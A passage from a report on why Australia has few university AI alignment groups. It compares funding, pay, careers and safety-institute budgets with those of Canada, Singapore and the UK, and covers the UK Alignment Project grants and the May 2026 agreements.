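Singapore instead based its AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University, so public money for AI safety went directly to a university. The institute is best known for testing and for bringing other countries together, so it is weaker evidence that this model produces alignment groups.

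### Philanthropy

Every philanthropic funder in the nine cases is based overseas, and little philanthropic money is available worldwide. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave about US$12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That amount would pay for few permanent groups in any country.

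Distance has not stopped Australians from winning this money, since Lazar, Goldstein and the Queensland researchers all did. Donors can also fund people without going through a university, which may matter more. In early 2026 the nonprofit Timaeus, with Murfet directing its research, advertised for researchers to join its alignment group in Melbourne and its hubs in Berkeley and London.

Scarce philanthropy cannot be the main difference between Australia and Canada or Singapore, because governments paid for most of the work in those two countries. But it leaves Australian researchers with fewer alternatives when the government does not pay.

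### Pay and posts abroad

Leike and Everitt went to companies, Murfet to a nonprofit, and Goldstein and Lazar to other universities, so higher pay can explain only some of the departures. The Timaeus advertisement offered contractors US$50 to US$100 an hour, based on salaries of US$80,000 to US$160,000 plus about 30 per cent because contractors get no paid leave or health insurance. The lowest of those salaries is close to an Australian lecturer's and the highest is well above it. The big companies can pay far more. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, as Weatherall points out, and no university will outbid the company for a researcher it wants to hire.

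Canadian researchers are also drawn abroad, probably more strongly, because American employers are just over the border. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Canada's best-known AI researchers, began working for Google in 2013. Yoshua Bengio stayed in Montreal, and his nonprofit, LawZero, has won British funding to develop an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Singapore recruits young scientists of any nationality with five-year fellowships. Both countries still lose people, but both give researchers who want to stay or move there something to apply for. Australia has long lost researchers in many subjects, but alignment seems unusual in having had so few to begin with.

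### Careers inside the university

There is little direct evidence on career incentives. Universities mostly hire to teach established subjects, and the people in the alignment cases held posts in mathematics, statistics, philosophy, computing and accident research. A young mathematician who switches to alignment may worry that a hiring committee will not know how to judge the work. But a committee that counts citations should view the field favourably, because other researchers often cite Australian AI safety articles.

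The Canadian grants suggest that academics can work on alignment without leaving their disciplines. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a tester who tries 100,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Jiang is a fellow, describes her project as a way to bring other fields' statistical tools for rare events to language models. Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto plans to train models on simulated data from high-energy physics. Because researchers know exactly how the simulation produced the data, they can check whether a model has learned the underlying process. Zhijing Jin, also in Toronto, is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents.

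Wei and Murfet did much the same with statistics and geometry. Academic habits may slow people down, but a year or two of funding was apparently enough to attract the Canadians.

### Budget cuts

ACU's budget cuts closed the institute where Goldstein worked, the clearest case of a university losing an alignment researcher for financial reasons. The link between cuts and losses is weaker elsewhere. ANU announced a large savings programme in October 2024, and Lazar's lab later moved to Baltimore, but there is no public evidence that the programme caused the move. CSIRO planned its 2025 job cuts mainly for units other than Data61. In the next budget update, the government gave the agency A$233 million over two years, partly to maintain its research capability.

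Canadian universities have also had budget problems, especially since the federal government capped international student numbers in 2024. CIFAR's safety programme grew anyway because its money came from outside university budgets. Cuts can explain why a department closes a small group, but not why so few departments had one when they had more money.

### Computing power

Weatherall cites a Tech Policy Design Institute assessment that securing computing power for research is one of Australia's key needs. Alignment researchers have this need when they study large models, and one paper in singular learning theory relied on computing from CSIRO.

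Much of the Australian work needs very little computing power, including the proofs of Hutter's students and Vamplew's small test worlds. Universities could most easily have built groups around such topics, but few did. Canada committed C$2 billion to AI computing in its 2024 budget, and the leaders of its four alignment projects also get specialised computing with their grants. Computing power probably limits which questions Australians can study more than whether they study alignment at all.

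### No frontier developer at home

Researchers near a company that builds the most advanced models can visit it, hire from it and sometimes test its systems early. In April 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the federal parliament, wrote in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model and that Australia had had no such opportunity. She attributed this to the British institute's larger budget, but that institute had also started earlier and is in the same city as Google DeepMind's headquarters. Charlton told the forum that by July the Australian institute was testing frontier models with technical partners.

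Google DeepMind has staff in Sydney, where Wei was a visiting researcher, so Australia has some contact with frontier developers. Other places do safety research without a local frontier developer. Singapore has none but led parts of both international testing exercises. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), a single British grant pays for five researchers in Tübingen, a German university town, to work full time for two years on whether models can tell when someone is testing them. This work requires capable models, which the researchers can study from Tübingen.

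The lack of steady funding reserved for the subject is the best supported of these explanations, because it is the one on which Canada and Australia differ most clearly. The departures make the funding shortage worse, because it is hard to bid for large grants or supervise students when a field has few senior people.

### What the safety institutes cost

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia promised to set up a safety institute, but it funded the institute only in the budget update at the end of 2025, as Ayres, the industry minister, had said it would. The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* gives the official figure as A$29.8 million over four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year. The four annual amounts, A$3.6 million, A$10.5 million, A$7.8 million and A$8.0 million, add up to A$29.9 million because the government rounded each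 one, which probably explains the total that Dudley-Nicholson reported. Weatherall's article gives a lower total, A$29.4 million, which matches neither the budget nor *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources prepared for the Senate.

The foreign figures below are approximate, in Australian dollars, and come from Weatherall and Dudley-Nicholson. The last column is the annual amount divided by the country's population.

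| Institute | Reported funding | Average a year | Per resident a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | 27 cents |
| United Kingdom | A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | A$120 million | A$1.70 |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 24 cents |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million | A$1.80 |

The British institute gets about 16 times as much funding as the Australian one, and Chaney gives the same figure. Canada is a more useful comparison for universities because its institute costs slightly less per resident than Australia's, yet its work includes a programme of university research. The Australian measure is meant to build "the capability within government" to monitor and respond to AI risks, and the budget entry mentions no research grants. A larger budget would let the Australian institute test more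 models, but would not by itself create university posts.

### The Alignment Project

The largest new source of money for university alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The Canadian institute and CIFAR were among the first backers. Australia's institute, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined by February 2026, when the first grants were announced and the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

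The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the winners:

1. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. Staff scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, how usable the results would be, and the ability of the team.
3. They invited 101 applicants to make a full proposal, and helped them improve their plans and budgets.
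4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board picked 60.

About one application in 13 succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Teams could also ask for cloud computing and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The largest grants are enough to start a small group, but they last for a fixed term, after which the university has to decide whether to keep funding it.

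It is unclear whether any of the 60 winners is Australian. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* places them in eight countries but does not name the countries, and the three projects the British institute described are Canadian and American. Australian researchers did have connections to the project. Lau, who worked on it, took questions about the British institute's research at the Sydney programme, in a session that Murfet chaired.

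Australian applicants had no Australian funder among the project's original backers. Canadian applicants were better placed, because CIFAR and the Canadian institute were already funding the project and CIFAR ran the Canadian grants through its own programme. Australia's late arrival may not have mattered much in a competition judged on quality, but it meant there was no Australian counterpart to those grants.

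Its effect on the next round is also uncertain. In February the British government expected to open a second round in the summer. The institute has since closed applications and, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Australians could already apply to its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 to eligible universities and nonprofits in any country. Under the terms in the institute's *Grants*, the fund normally pays monthly in arrears as a project meets its milestones, so a university has to cover salaries first, which is a bigger obstacle for a lecturer at a regional university than for a rich department.

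### The agreements of May 2026

Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims for the British agreement: sharing information on AI capabilities, risks and testing; doing joint research on measuring and managing risks; and supporting the international network of safety institutes. Charlton said the agreements would give Australia access to its partners' testing methods, expertise and intelligence on the risks of advanced systems.

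This is a gain for the government's own testers, since the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and started several years earlier. The published aims don't include funding or university posts. Joint research could still involve universities indirectly, as it has involved CSIRO, whose alignment project has British partners. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* also lists "domestic technical experts", many of whom are academics, among those the Australian institute works with.

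In the short run the institute may draw people out of universities. It was still recruiting in June 2026, and Salmon's appointment suggests that some of its experienced staff will come from academia. If it takes on the independent assessments of advanced models that the government promised in November, it will need many more testers. Steady jobs in Canberra could later make a doctorate in alignment look like a safer choice, but universities would still need staff to supervise the students.

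### The Australian AI Safety Forum

The forum has brought the field together at least twice, in 2024 and at the University of Sydney in July 2026. It is useful to universities mostly for the contacts people make there. A mathematician can meet officials who want models tested, and a doctoral student can learn of an alignment group at another university. At the 2026 meeting, Kate Conroy set out plans for the institute to work on the risks of frontier models and on present harms, especially to vulnerable Australians. Weatherall reports strong support at the meeting for a much larger institute budget.

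Tim Ayres had defended the existing budget to a Senate committee a few weeks earlier. He called it a substantial investment and said the institute would "get stronger and better over time". He also said that it sits inside a department, as its British and Canadian counterparts do. But both of those governments also pay for alignment research in universities, and Charlton described the Australian institute's plans at the forum without mentioning any grants or posts for universities. Four grants of the size CIFAR awarded would cost about A$700,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the institute's average annual budget.
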